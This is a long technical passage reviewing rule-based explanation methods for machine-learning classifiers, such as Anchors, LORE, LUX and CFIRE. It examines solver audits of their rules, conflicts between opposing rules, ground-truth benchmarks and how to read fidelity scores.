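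Some cases are harder than those averages suggest. In the 2019 audit, checking an anchor took between 0.05 and 0.17 seconds on four datasets but 1.33 seconds on german, the one with the most features. Repairing an anchor there took 8.26 seconds, and finding the shortest sufficient rule took 63 seconds. The slower search did produce shorter rules, with 6.3 literals on average compared with 9.0 for the repaired ones. Finding a rule from which nothing can be dropped takes at most one solver call per literal, but finding the shortest such rule belongs to a harder class of problems and can take exponentially many calls.

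Model size is a tighter limit. Marques-Silva's 2023 survey lists efficient methods for decision trees, decision lists, random forests, boosted trees and several simpler classifiers, but says that scalability is still a problem for neural networks. The largest networks in the 2022 experiments had hidden layers of 64, 32, 24 and 2 neurons. Newer work still focuses on models that solvers can handle. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* covers linear classifiers that may decline to answer, and *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) covers boosted trees. Anchors needs no formula, and people have run it on language models with billions of weights, but no solver is available to check its rules for models of that size.

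Rules need to be short enough to read. The repaired rules in the audit used between 15% and 50% of the features on average, compared with 10% to 23% for the anchors. Ignatiev and colleagues consider that still quite good for interpretability. However, nine conditions on a credit applicant are a lot to keep in mind, and the two-condition anchor they replace is shorter because it leaves out conditions the rule needs to hold for every input.

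A guaranteed rule may also apply to very few inputs, because a standard abductive explanation fixes each feature it mentions at its exact value in the input. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) gives the example of an iris flower with a sepal width of 1.8 and a petal length of 3.7. Anchors returns "sepal width at most 3.0 and petal length above 1.5, so versicolor", which covers a wide range of flowers but has no guarantee. A rule that requires a petal length of exactly 3.7 has the guarantee but would match hardly any other flower. The audits avoided this problem by dividing numerical features into intervals beforehand, so a literal could mean "age between 37 and 48".

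*Beyond Explaining Predictions* points out that an abductive explanation, by definition, guarantees only the predicted class, and that the model's confidence may vary greatly among the inputs that match. In the zoo model, the repaired rule holds for both venomous and harmless snakes. The reptile score is 0.083 above the next-highest class for a venomous snake, but only 0.009 above it for a harmless one. A reader can't tell from the rule that the prediction for the harmless snake was close.

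*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) seeks a compromise between Anchors and full certainty. It studies sets of features that, when held fixed, keep the prediction the same with at least a chosen probability. Allowing exceptions, as Anchors does, makes the rules shorter, but here the program calculates the probability from the structure of the model instead of estimating it from queries. The method covers decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers (which weigh each feature independently) and certain classifiers that take the form of graphs, and it always needs access to the model. A person who can only submit applications and read the answers can't use any of these methods, but can still compare the rules an explainer returns with one another.

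## Checking the rules against one another

Comparing the rules that describe a classifier can sometimes prove that at least one of them is wrong. A classifier gives each input exactly one class, so if one rule assigns an applicant to "grant" and another assigns the same applicant to "deny", at least one of the rules is false for that applicant. This check uses only the text of the rules, so it works for models of any size and doesn't require the model's formula or any queries to the model.

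One query to the classifier shows which of the two conflicting rules is false for that input, which the conflict alone does not. Someone can make up an applicant who matches both rules, submit the application, and see which rule named the wrong class. If there are more than two classes, both rules may be wrong.

### When two rules can match the same input

In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva give an exact test for negative overlap. Write E₁ and E₂ for the if-parts of two rules with different classes, and B for the *domain constraints*, which are the facts about the features that every valid input must satisfy. The rules overlap exactly when some input satisfies

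B and E₁ and E₂

A logical solver can answer this with one call per pair of rules. The calls are fast because the formula leaves out the model, which was the hard part of the audits by Ignatiev and colleagues. In the largest case, a laptop checked about 89,000 pairs in 11 seconds.

The paper's toy example shows why the constraints are needed. One rule predicts class 1 if salary is above 0 and weight is above 90. Another predicts class 0 if size is above 120 and weight is below 85. These rules can't both match the same input, but the solver treats "weight above 90" and "weight below 85" as unrelated yes/no variables until a constraint links them. A third rule predicts class 1 for blue items with a salary above 0, an age above 10, a weight above 80 and any size except 140. This rule does overlap with the class 0 rule, for example at a weight of 82 and a size of 130.

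Two opposing rules that share no feature overlap unless a constraint prevents it. For example, "steady job" and "past default" overlap because someone can have both. Short rules are especially prone to conflict because they are less likely to share a feature.

If a classifier consists of rules, the test can also prove a rule right. When a rule overlaps with no rule for another class, its if-part is a sufficient conjunction, because nothing else in the model can override it. Such classifiers often fail the test, however. About 50% of opposite-class pairs overlapped in rule sets learned by the Orange data-mining toolkit, and 99% did in those from Boomer, which adds up the votes of many rules. These overlaps are not errors, since the classifier has its own procedure for settling them. An overlap between a post-hoc explainer's rules does prove an error, but those rules can be wrong even if none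 overlap, because they are not the model itself.

### Conflicts among anchors

Siala and colleagues applied this test when they reran the original Anchors experiments. They generated anchors for the whole validation set and checked every pair of anchors for different classes. All twelve combinations of dataset and model produced conflicts.

| Dataset | Model | Test accuracy | Anchors | Conflicting pairs | Share of opposite-class pairs | Conflicts per anchor |
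|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | Random forest | 75.5% | 321 | 65 | 0.25% | 0.4 |
| Recidivism | XGBoost | 74.3% | 333 | 87 | 0.31% | 0.5 |
| Recidivism | Neural network | 71.5% | 341 | 150 | 0.52% | 0.9 |
| Recidivism | Logistic regression | 60.0% | 196 | 735 | 7.81% | 7.5 |
| Lending | Random forest | 83.6% | 278 | 207 | 1.18% | 1.5 |
| Lending | Logistic regression | 83.5% | 50 | 54 | 9.38% | 2.2 |
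| Lending | XGBoost | 82.9% | 260 | 384 | 2.47% | 3.0 |
| Lending | Neural network | 82.5% | 159 | 66 | 1.07% | 0.8 |
| Adult | Random forest | 85.6% | 558 | 2,534 | 3.27% | 9.1 |
| Adult | XGBoost | 84.3% | 565 | 3,195 | 4.03% | 11.3 |
| Adult | Neural network | 83.6% | 597 | 3,212 | 3.61% | 10.8 |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 83.0% | 378 | 2,788 | 7.86% | 14.8 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the average number of conflicts per anchor. It is twice the number of conflicting pairs divided by the number of anchors, because each conflict involves two anchors. This average ranks the settings differently from the share of opposite-class pairs that conflict. Logistic regression on lending has the highest share, 9.38%, but an average anchor there conflicts with only about two others. XGBoost on adult has a share of only 4.03% but five times as many conflicts per anchor, because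 it has more anchors. That share implies about 79,300 opposite-class pairs, so the 565 anchors divide into groups of roughly 305 and 260. Each anchor could therefore conflict with hundreds of others, and 4% of those is about eleven.

If the conflicts were spread at random, almost every anchor in that setting would have at least one, compared with about a third of the anchors for the random forest on recidivism. The real conflicts are probably spread less evenly, since a broad anchor can conflict with many narrow ones. In the most concentrated case, 57 anchors from each class could account for all 3,195 conflicts on adult, leaving four fifths of the anchors with none. The published totals don't show how concentrated the conflicts are.

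The totals are also a poor measure of how many anchors are false. One false anchor can cause every conflict it is part of, up to about 305 in this setting, so 3,195 conflicts prove only that at least eleven of the 565 anchors are false. The 2019 solver audit found a counterexample for 80.5% of the anchors it checked for a boosted-tree model on adult. The two results are compatible because comparing rules exposes a false rule only if the explainer happens to return an opposing rule that matches one of the same inputs.

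### Conflicts that no real person would meet

Two opposing anchors count as conflicting if the domain constraints allow an input that satisfies both, even if that input never occurs. In the experiment, a program generated these constraints, and each one relates conditions on a single feature. The constraints can exclude a person who is both under 30 and over 40, but not an unmarried husband. An anchor that requires "husband" therefore counts as conflicting with an opposing anchor that requires "never married". Yu and colleagues found that constraints linking different features removed most of the counterexamples to anchors for boosted trees. The conflict counts include no such correction, so some of the 3,195 pairs may overlap only on people who cannot exist.

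The experiment therefore doesn't refute Ribeiro and colleagues, who expected clashes to be rare among test instances. The new figures count pairs of rules, not people who match both. Two anchors may conflict only for one rare combination of age, occupation and working hours. Both can then still have their promised precision of 0.95, and it may be that no test instance matches both.

The 2025 experiment also compared all the anchors, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues' selection procedure would show the user only a few, chosen to cover as many validation inputs as possible together. Ten anchors, five for each class, form 25 opposing pairs, so at the conflict rate for XGBoost on the adult dataset, a random selection of that size would contain one conflict on average. The selection procedure might produce more or fewer conflicts, because it discourages overlap among people in the validation set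 but also prefers broad rules, which can overlap more outside it.

Short rules conflict easily, but the content of the anchors may explain why the shares aren't higher. Ribeiro and colleagues report that marital status appears in many of the anchors for adult, and that in lending the credit score alone decides extreme cases. Opposing anchors that mention the same feature usually require different values of it and so can't both apply to the same input.

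### Whether better models have fewer conflicts

Siala and colleagues observe that the models with the best predictions tend to have the lowest share of conflicts, and they suggest that the quality of anchors depends on the quality of the model. Their table only partly supports this. On recidivism, conflicts increase with each step down in test accuracy. On adult, XGBoost and the neural network break the pattern, since the more accurate of the two has more conflicts. On lending, the least accurate model has the fewest conflicts, and logistic regression, whose accuracy is within a tenth of a point of the best, has by far the most. However, all four lending models are within about one point of each other, so their ranking may be due to chance in the test set. Across datasets, the relation reverses. Every recidivism model is less accurate than every adult model, yet three of the four have far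 fewer conflicts than any adult model.

There is also no direct reason for the classifier's accuracy to matter, because a conflict involves only the rules and the model's outputs, not the true labels. A classifier that denied every applicant would predict repayment poorly, but an explainer that reported its outputs correctly could not produce two opposing rules about it.

Logistic regression has the highest share of conflicts in all three datasets. It also had the broadest anchors in the 2018 experiments. On recidivism, its average anchor covered 6.8% of the test inputs, compared with 4.8% for boosted trees and 1.1% for a neural network, and the order was the same on the other two datasets. Broad rules leave more room for overlap, but breadth can't be the whole explanation. Anchors for logistic regression and boosted trees covered almost the same share of the lending data, 28.6% and 28.4%,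 while their conflict shares in 2025 were 9.38% and 2.47%. Twelve settings are too few to separate the effects of accuracy, breadth and model type.

### Rules that are right only in their own neighbourhood

Two rules can conflict even if each is perfectly accurate for the inputs from which the explainer learned it. Suppose a bank's classifier requires an income above 900 from applicants aged 25 or under and above 500 from everyone older. In the neighbourhood of a 40-year-old, all the applicants are over 25, and the explainer returns "income above 500, so grant". In the neighbourhood of a 22-year-old, they are all 25 or under, and it returns "income at most 900, so deny". Age made no difference within either neighbourhood, so neither rule mentions it, and an applicant with an income of 700 matches both.

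A larger neighbourhood around the 22-year-old would have included people over 25, and the rule would then have needed a condition on age. Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, treat the rule's dependence on the neighbourhood as a separate source of uncertainty. Whoever builds the explainer chooses the neighbourhood's size, shape and sampling, and several choices can be equally plausible. The rule usually does not state its neighbourhood, so a reader may assume it holds everywhere. Showing the neighbourhood beside the rule would help, but Bobek and Mozolewski consider this rarely feasible when there are many features.

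Their measure of conflict counts real data points instead of possible inputs. Let C₁ and C₂ be the sets of data points that two rules match, and let N be the k data points nearest to the input being explained. The rules contradict each other near that input if they name different classes and

|C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ N| / |(C₁ ∪ C₂) ∩ N| ≥ τ

that is, if the points matching both rules make up at least a share τ of the points matching either. For the rules "steady job, so grant" and "past default, so deny", with all hundred past applicants as the neighbourhood, three people match both rules and 80 match at least one. The ratio is 3.75%, well above the threshold of 1% that Bobek and Mozolewski use.

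This avoids what they call phantom conflicts, which lie in regions without data. But a region can be empty simply because the sample missed it. If the sample had not included the three applicants with both a job and a default, the ratio would be zero and would miss the conflict, although both rules would still be false. The solver test would still report it. The solver test can therefore overcount conflicts by including people who can't exist, while the ratio can undercount them by ignoring people who haven't applied yet.

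Bobek and Mozolewski score a rule by comparing it with the rules of the k nearest data points. Each contradiction contributes its overlap ratio times a weight between 0.5 and 1, which is higher if the two rules use the same features, and the score is the average over all k comparisons. A score of 0.025 could mean that one neighbouring rule in ten contradicts the rule across a quarter of their joint coverage, or that one in forty contradicts it completely.

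### Narrowing the rules

The same paper proposes a repair. The program takes the data points that match both rules, finds the single question that best separates their conflicting predictions, and adds the answer as a condition to a rule that is too general. In the income example, the applicants who match both rules earn between 500 and 900, and the best question is whether they are older than 25. The rules become "income above 500 and older than 25, so grant" and "income at most 900 and at most 25, so deny", both of which are true of the classifier. The program narrows a rule only if the narrowed rule still matches the input it was meant to explain.

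Bobek and Mozolewski tested this on six standard datasets with LUX, an explainer that trains small decision trees on local neighbourhoods, as LORE does. Across 1,350 combinations of dataset and settings, the average conflict score fell from 0.0254 to 0.0230. Reductions on individual datasets ranged from 5.7%, on the dataset with the most conflict, to 13.5%, with a mean of 10.6%.

Narrowing a rule can sometimes raise its score, contrary to the paper's claim. The number of data points shared by two rules cannot grow, but its ratio to the number matched by either rule can. Suppose one rule matches ten people and another matches three, with two people in common. The ratio is 2/11, or 18%. If an added condition cuts the first rule down to two people, one of them shared, the ratio rises to 1/4, or 25%. The average score did fall on all six datasets in the experiments, but this does not guarantee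 that it always will.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the narrowed rules describe the model better. Bobek and Mozolewski report that "predictive fidelity" barely changed, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and mistaken predictions) of 0.748 before narrowing and 0.749 after. They computed it against the true labels, so it measures the rules' accuracy, not their agreement with the model. The score also doesn't reflect conflicts among the rules, because when several rules match an input, a vote weighted by confidence picks a single class.

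### What conflict resolution hides

A system that predicts with overlapping rules needs a way to choose between them. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) combines many local explanations into one formula per class. It builds each formula separately and allows formulas for different classes to overlap. If an input satisfies several formulas, the method predicts the class of the satisfied conjunction with the highest accuracy.

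One of their examples concerns a model that predicts whether people donated blood in a certain period. CFIRE describes it with two rules:

- amount above 250 and up to 4,250, so no donation
- recency above 1 and up to 4, and amount above 1,250 and up to 8,500, so donation

Someone with a recency of 3 and an amount of 2,000 matches both rules. This is the only opposing pair in the set, so every pair that could conflict does. The set can still have a reported precision of 0.933 because the tie-break picks one rule when both match. If the second rule is more accurate, the first means "amount above 250 and up to 4,250, unless the second rule applies". The rules then form a decision list, but the formulas don't show the order, so a reader who applies the first rule as written will sometimes get a different answer from the one that was scored.

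Müller and colleagues used the same tie-break to score Anchors, which has no procedure of its own for combining rules into predictions. Their set of anchors for the blood-donation model contains three conjunctions for one class and two for the other. One of the six pairs of conjunctions for opposite classes overlaps, where time is above 50.11, amount is above 1,930.35 and recency is at most 4.03, so the score depends on both the anchors and the tie-break.

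Merging the rules is another option. In *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) collect rules about one input from several explainers and fuse them into a single rule. They present this as resolving conflicting explanations, but the rules in their example of ambiguity all predict the same class and differ only in the features they mention, so all of them may be true. Because the fusion works on one input at a time, the fused rules for two inputs of different classes can still overlap.

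Fusing true rules can even produce a false one. One proposed method keeps only the conditions that all the rules share. For a loan applicant with a steady job, savings and no default, "steady job and savings" and "steady job and no default" are both sufficient. The only condition they share is "steady job", which is optimistic. PHAR recalculates the fused rule's confidence on test data, so a reader would see a figure such as 96.5%, but not that the rule came from two rules without exceptions. Another method keeps every condition and takes the widest range for each feature. If one rule covers incomes of 500 to 900 and ages of 20 to 40, and another covers incomes of 700 to 2,000 and ages of 30 to 35, the fused rule covers a 22-year-old with an income of 1,500, whom neither original rule covered. The simplest method keeps the rule with the best score and discards the rest.

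Ribeiro and colleagues mentioned two remedies. Alerting the user to a conflict hides nothing, while raising the precision threshold removes only conflicts whose exceptions appear in the explainer's sample. Amgoud and colleagues' Coherence axiom prevents conflicts, but satisfying it requires either longer rules or rules that may describe a substitute classifier.

Resolving conflicts is riskier when the rules do not all describe the same classifier. Bobek and Mozolewski applied their repair to rules about the operating state of a shearer, a machine that cuts coal in a mine. A random forest recognised the state from sensor readings, and LUX supplied rules to explain the forest. They added expert-written rules and protected them, so that in any conflict only the LUX rule could be narrowed. The conflict score fell by 69%, and the F1 score rose by 15%.

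The expert rules describe the shearer, while the LUX rules are supposed to describe the random forest. A conflict between two such rules doesn't prove that either is false, because the forest may have learned something wrong about the shearer and the LUX rule may accurately describe that error. In that case, narrowing the LUX rule would bring the explanation closer to the experts' knowledge but remove the evidence of the forest's mistake.

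## Experiments in which the right rule is known

The rules about the coal shearer described two different things, the machine and the classifier that monitors it. Anyone who tests an explainer against a known answer has to make the same distinction. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates the features that determine the labels in the data from the features that influence the model's predictions. An explainer should report the second kind, even if the model has learned something false.

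The safest design is to write the classifier by hand. A researcher decides that it grants a loan for "savings and no default", gives it to the explainer as if it were opaque, and compares the explainer's rule with the real one. A more realistic design puts a rule into the training data and trains a model on them, but the model may not learn that rule. An explainer that describes such a model correctly then gets a bad score for the model's mistake. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows a small neural network that does not follow the feature importances built into its training data. Researchers can guard against this by first testing whether the model has learned the rule. In *AIDE* (2024), which presents an explainer that returns training examples instead of rules, one planted rule is that all French messages are spam. The researchers count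 the explainer's score only after checking that the model has learned this rule. The data must also encode exactly one rationale, according to a catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence. If every applicant with a steady job also had savings, a model could rely on either fact, and the data would not show which explanation was right.

### Logic Explained Networks on two known functions

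Fioravanti and colleagues trained Logic Explained Networks on data from two functions they had chosen, "exclusive or" applied to rounded inputs and the capped sum min(1, x + y). For each function, they sampled 1,000 training points and 250 validation points uniformly from the unit square. They placed 1,000 test points where mistakes were most likely, around the central class boundary for "exclusive or" and around the incoherent triangle for the capped sum.

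| | Exclusive or | Capped sum |
|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy: training, validation, test | 100%, 100%, 95.5% | 99.9%, 99.2%, 88.4% |
| Coherence: training, validation, test | 100%, 100%, 94.8% | 98.5%, 97.6%, 67.1% |
| Formula for class 0 and its score | (x and y) or (not x and not y): 94.8% | not y: 67.1% |
| Formula for class 1 and its score | (x and not y) or (y and not x): 94.8% | x or not x: 75.7% |

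The preprint calls the formula scores "fidelity" and the version published at the KR 2025 conference calls them "accuracy", but the functions and numbers are the same.

For "exclusive or", the network returned the right formulas. They give the true label every time when applied to the rounded inputs, so they would match the network's prediction whenever the network is right, 95.5% of the time. The reported agreement is slightly lower, at 94.8%, probably because x and y in these formulas are not the raw inputs. An extra layer first computes two new values from the inputs, and a training penalty pushes those values to round in a way that fits the labels. A reader therefore can't apply the formulas to a new point without knowing how the network computes x and y.

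The results for the capped sum were much worse. The formula for class 1, "x or not x", is true of every input, so its score of 75.7% is the share of test points in class 1. The formula for class 0, "not y", contradicts the class 1 formula wherever y is below 0.5.

The 67.1% for "not y" overstates how good that formula is as a rule. This assumes that the score counts a point as correct when the formula is true and the class is 0, or when the formula is false and the class is 1. Only 24.3% of the test points are in class 0, and the formula is wrong on 32.9%. Even if every class 0 point matches "not y", the rule's precision is only 24.3/(24.3 + 32.9), or about 42%. Most of the points counted as correct have a high y, so the rule "not y, so class 0" doesn't apply to them.

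### Why the flag improves the score

Fioravanti and colleagues then gave the explainer a third input, a flag that marks points where rounding the inputs changes the class. The new formulas were "not x and no flag" for class 0 and "x or flag" for class 1. Each is the negation of the other, so they can't conflict. Both scored 83.8%. Fioravanti and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that coherence is useful in practice.

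But with two classes, a flag of this kind yields a perfect rule for any classifier. The rule looks up the class of the rounded input and reverses it if the flag is set. This would work even if each point's class had been chosen by coin toss. Since setting the flag requires knowing the classifier's answer, a high score is little evidence that a reader could predict the decision.

The formulas in the experiment don't make full use of the flag, because they leave out y. At (0.1, 0.9), the capped sum is 1 and the class is 1. The flag is off because the rounded point, (0, 1), is also in class 1. Because x is low and the flag is off, the new formula wrongly gives class 0.

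How much this omission lowers a formula's score depends on where the test points are. The last column of the next table shows how the same formulas would score against the true function if the points were spread evenly over the square. These scores follow from the areas of its regions.

| Formula | Reported test score | Evenly spread points |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 if not y | 67.1% | 62.5% |
| Always class 1 | 75.7% | 87.5% |
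| Class 1 if x or flag | 83.8% | 75% |
| Class 1 if x or y or flag | not reported | 100% |

On evenly spread points, the formula with the flag does worse than always answering "class 1", because it is wrong throughout the quarter of the square where x is low and y is high. Fioravanti and colleagues extracted and scored the formulas on the same test set, so a different test set might also have produced different formulas. The gain from 75.7% to 83.8% was measured on those 1,000 points and doesn't show that the flag helps in general.

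### The unexplained 98.5%

The 98.5% coherence reported for the capped sum on training data is hard to reconcile with the geometry. The function is incoherent on an eighth of the square, so uniform points should give a coherence of about 87.5%. Among 1,000 points, 125 should be incoherent, give or take about ten, but the reported figure means only 15 were. The validation figure is also too high, with six incoherent points out of 250 where about 31 would be expected.

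Neither chance nor errors by the network can explain a gap this large. The network misclassified only one training point in a thousand. Even if it had given the wrong class at the corner (0, 0), the points below the diagonal would have been incoherent instead of those above it, and they fill the same area, an eighth of the square. A different rounding threshold doesn't help enough. With the best choice, 1/3 for both inputs, the formula "x or y" is wrong on three triangles, each with an area of 1/72, which caps coherence at 95.8%.

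Two explanations remain, and each contradicts something in print. First, the network may have computed its own versions of x and y, as it did for "exclusive or", where training coherence reached 100%. But the preprint says that the capped sum used the data directly, with no penalty for incoherence. (The conference version omits this sentence.) Second, the training points may not have been uniform and may have mostly missed the triangle. That would also help explain why accuracy dropped from 99.2% on the validation points to 88.4% on the test points, since the network would have seen few examples from the region where it was tested. The drop is only weak evidence for this explanation, though, because test points close to a class boundary are difficult anyway. Neither publication shows which explanation is right, so the 98.5% is not evidence that incoherence is rare in ordinary data.

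### A loan model with readable rules

The two functions above have only two inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner*, tested Anchors on a model that predicts real loan defaults but whose rules a person can read. They took 100,000 records from Lending Club and divided the features into three groups: the loan itself, the borrower's credit history, and personal details such as income. Each group has its own small network, in which every hidden unit computes

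the product over all i of (1 − wᵢ(1 − xᵢ))

where each input xᵢ and each weight wᵢ is 0 or 1. A factor is 0 only if the unit uses that input (wᵢ = 1) and the condition is false (xᵢ = 0). The product is therefore 1 exactly when all the conditions that the unit uses are true, which makes each unit a conjunction. The rest of the model weighs these conjunctions and adds them up. Its accuracy was 86.5%, the same as that of an XGBoost model and better than the 82.2% of a single decision tree.

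Chen and colleagues then treated the model as opaque and used Anchors to explain a predicted default. The anchor included the condition "loan amount at least 9.5". (The amounts appear to be natural logarithms, which would make this about $13,400.) None of the rules the applicant had triggered contained this condition. Chen and colleagues conclude that the explanation is wrong and would mislead the applicant, who might ask for a smaller loan without improving the chance of approval.

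The case shows that an anchor can differ from the rules a model applied, so the anchor fails on the computational reading, but it may still be true of the model's outputs. When a model adds up rules, its prediction also depends on which rules did not apply. One example rule printed by Chen and colleagues covers individual applications with a last payment of at least 8.0 and a loan amount below 9.2, and its weight counts against default. An applicant who asks for 9.5 or more can't trigger this rule. The condition in the anchor may therefore help to secure the prediction, much as the literals in the repaired reptile rule kept the scores of other classes down.

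For the same reason, asking for a smaller loan might have helped this applicant after all, if the other two conditions of the favourable rule were met and the rule's weight was large enough to change the outcome. Lowering the loan amount and running the model again would have shown whether it did, but Chen and colleagues do not report doing so.

They also searched for a mismatch and describe the one they found, but they don't say how many anchors they examined, so we can't estimate a failure rate from this one case.

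### Benchmarks with many known answers

Measuring how often explanations differ from the right rule requires repeating the comparison over many classifiers or inputs. Guidotti (2020), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, proposed generating transparent classifiers automatically, so that the reason for every decision is known. He objects to judging explainers by fidelity alone because an explanation can lead to the same decision as the classifier through different conditions, as in the zoo rule with its irrelevant condition about teeth. The Python toolbox teex now includes a generator of this type, SenecaDR, and its *Generating data with available g.t. decision rule explanations* describes how to obtain the true decision rules from it.

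Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, including Guidotti himself, point out that generated rule systems can only test explainers that work from inputs and outputs, because these systems contain no trained network to examine. This hardly matters for Anchors and LORE, which only need to query the classifier. A greater concern is that a hand-written classifier may be simpler and tidier than anything a learning algorithm would produce.

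Their own benchmark therefore uses trained models. For tabular data, they gave each of three features a value between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01 and labelled an input "yes" if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

They trained a neural network on these labels. To measure how much a feature mattered for one prediction, they lowered it by one step and recorded how much the network's output changed. Because the standard is the network's own behaviour, even an inaccurate model can serve as a test case. They needed this for time series, where their classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63.

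LORE was the only rule explainer tested. The other methods return an importance for each feature, so LORE's output was converted into importances too. The similarity score takes the smaller of the true and reported importance for each feature and adds these values up. If each set of importances sums to 1, a perfect explanation scores 1.

| Method | Mean similarity to the known importances |
|---|---|
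| Gradient | 0.980 |
| LORE | 0.784 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

Gradient's first place means little because the method reports the slope of the network's output for each feature, which is almost the same quantity as the change in output after a step of 0.01.

LORE's second place is also hard to interpret. At an input where all three features have the same value, the true importances are close to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. An explanation that gave each feature a third, and so contained no information, would score 1/3 + 2/7 + 1/7 there, or 0.76. Its average score over all inputs may well be lower, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report no such baseline. Converting rules to importances also discards the content of the rules. "If x₁ is above 0.7, then yes" and "if x₁ is above 0.4, then yes" mention the same feature, but one may be true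 and the other false. The benchmark therefore tests only whether LORE weighs the features correctly, not whether its rules are true.

*A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, a 2025 doctoral project by Moustafa, tests Anchors. Moustafa defines twelve ways of producing a label, from a straight line in one feature to a threshold on ten squared features. He combines them into 4,082 datasets, each with 10,000 rows and 48 features, and trains a standard model, such as a random forest, on each. The benchmark consists of eleven of these datasets, ranging from the worst model performance to the best. He records which features produced each row's label and compares the explainer's features with them.

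Moustafa reports that LIME and Anchors had different strengths and that the difficulty of the dataset affected both, but he gives no scores. Scores from this design would also be hard to interpret. The list describes the data, not the forest, so on the dataset where the forest performed worst, an explainer could score lower for correctly reporting what the forest relied on. Within a dataset, different groups of rows get their labels by different methods. The twelve methods together use exactly 48 features, so no separate column identifies the group. Unless the feature values themselves define the groups, the forest can't determine which method applies to a row.

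The benchmark's "conciseness" measure gives scores that are too high. It is 1 minus the share of irrelevant features that the explainer names. If two of the 48 features matter and an explanation names those two plus two others, it has named two of the 46 irrelevant features, so its conciseness is 95.7% even though half of the features it names are irrelevant.

### From toy models to large ones

A toy model can refute the general claim that a method returns rules that match the model, because a single function for which it can't do so is a counterexample. Large networks also contain many sums like the capped sum. But the frequency of failure in a toy model doesn't carry over to them. Even with the function and the formula unchanged, the flagged formula's score falls from 83.8% to 75% when the points change.

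The choice of function matters just as much. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), which introduced the explainer LUX, compares how LORE, Anchors and EXPLAN approximate a known boundary. When the boundary is a slanted line, their rules are overcomplicated, because conditions on single features fit such a line badly. A benchmark of hand-written rule systems favours rule explainers because rules fit all of its boundaries exactly, while the capped sum puts them at a disadvantage.

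Tests on small models also understate how often some failures occur. A thousand points cover a square fairly densely, but with thirty yes/no features they cover only about one in a million possible inputs. Explainers are therefore likely to miss counterexamples and produce optimistic rules more often for large models than in tests with two or three features. A benchmark with a short true rule also can't show what an explainer does when no short rule is true, which may be the normal situation for a large network.

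The readable loan model avoids several of these problems. It has twenty features, its data come from real borrowers, it predicts about as well as comparable opaque models, and all its rules are documented. Running Anchors on thousands of its applicants and checking every anchor against the model would show how often the explanations contradict that model, rather than giving only a single case, as in 2023.

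## What fidelity scores on test data show

Few opaque classifiers come with documented rules like those of the readable loan model, so researchers usually measure fidelity on held-out data, meaning inputs not used to build the classifier or the explainer. Müller and colleagues, for example, trained the classifier on about 80% of most datasets, used another 10% to extract rules, and kept the rest for testing.

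Testing on held-out inputs prevents an explainer from scoring well by memorising the inputs it was fitted to. If the test inputs come from the same population as future inputs, the score is also a good estimate of how often the explainer will agree with the classifier. For example, 980 matches in 1,000 put fidelity at 98%, give or take about one point. But this average gives little information about which inputs the two disagree on.

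### Rare inputs, small classes and inputs without a rule

Small test sets often contain no examples of rare disagreements. The wine dataset that Müller and colleagues used leaves about 36 wines for testing. Rules that disagree with the classifier on 2% of all inputs have a 48% chance of a perfect score on that test. A perfect score on 36 inputs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with disagreement on up to 8% of all inputs.

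Small classes have little effect on a fidelity score averaged over all test cases. Suppose a classifier flags 2 of every 100 card payments as fraud. The rule "never fraud" agrees with the classifier on 98% of payments but contradicts it on every flagged one. Scoring each class separately and averaging the two scores gives (100% + 0%)/2, or 50%.

The score also depends on how the tester treats inputs that match no rule. Suppose a set of rules covers 60 inputs out of 100 and gives the classifier's class for 57 of them, so its precision is 95%. If uncovered inputs count as errors, the score is 57%. If the tester assigns a default class to the other 40 and it matches the classifier's class for 30 of them, the score is 87%.

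CFIRE, Müller and colleagues' method for combining local explanations into one formula per class, shows how far these figures can diverge. For each input in a class, a local explainer rates how much each feature contributed to the prediction. CFIRE finds sets of important features that recur across the class and draws the smallest box around the inputs that share them. If the box also contains inputs of other classes, a decision tree divides it. CFIRE then selects boxes until they cover as much of the class as possible. Each box is one conjunction. Because a box ends at its outermost examples, inputs beyond them often match no rule.

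Müller and colleagues trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 datasets, 700 in all, because equally accurate networks can reach the same predictions in different ways. They compared CFIRE with Anchors, first limiting Anchors to as many conjunctions as CFIRE used, then removing the limit. In the table, precision is calculated only on inputs that match a rule, while the F1 score also falls when inputs match no rule.

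| Dataset | CFIRE: precision, F1 | Anchors, same limit: precision, F1 | Anchors, no limit: precision, F1 | Mean number of conjunctions: CFIRE, unlimited Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel plate faults | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.76, 0.27 | 0.85, 0.84 | 18, 70 |
| Home-equity credit | 0.89, 0.86 | 0.80, 0.56 | 0.89, 0.89 | 14, 68 |
| Iris flowers | 0.96, 0.87 | 0.94, 0.72 | 0.94, 0.92 | 5, 9 |
| Wine | 0.85, 0.66 | 0.88, 0.50 | 0.95, 0.87 | 4, 10 |

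On the steel data, CFIRE and the limited Anchors have the same precision, but CFIRE has an F1 score of 0.76 and the limited Anchors have one of 0.27. On the iris data, the limited Anchors reach a precision of 0.94 even though, for all 50 networks, at least one of the three kinds of iris has no rule.

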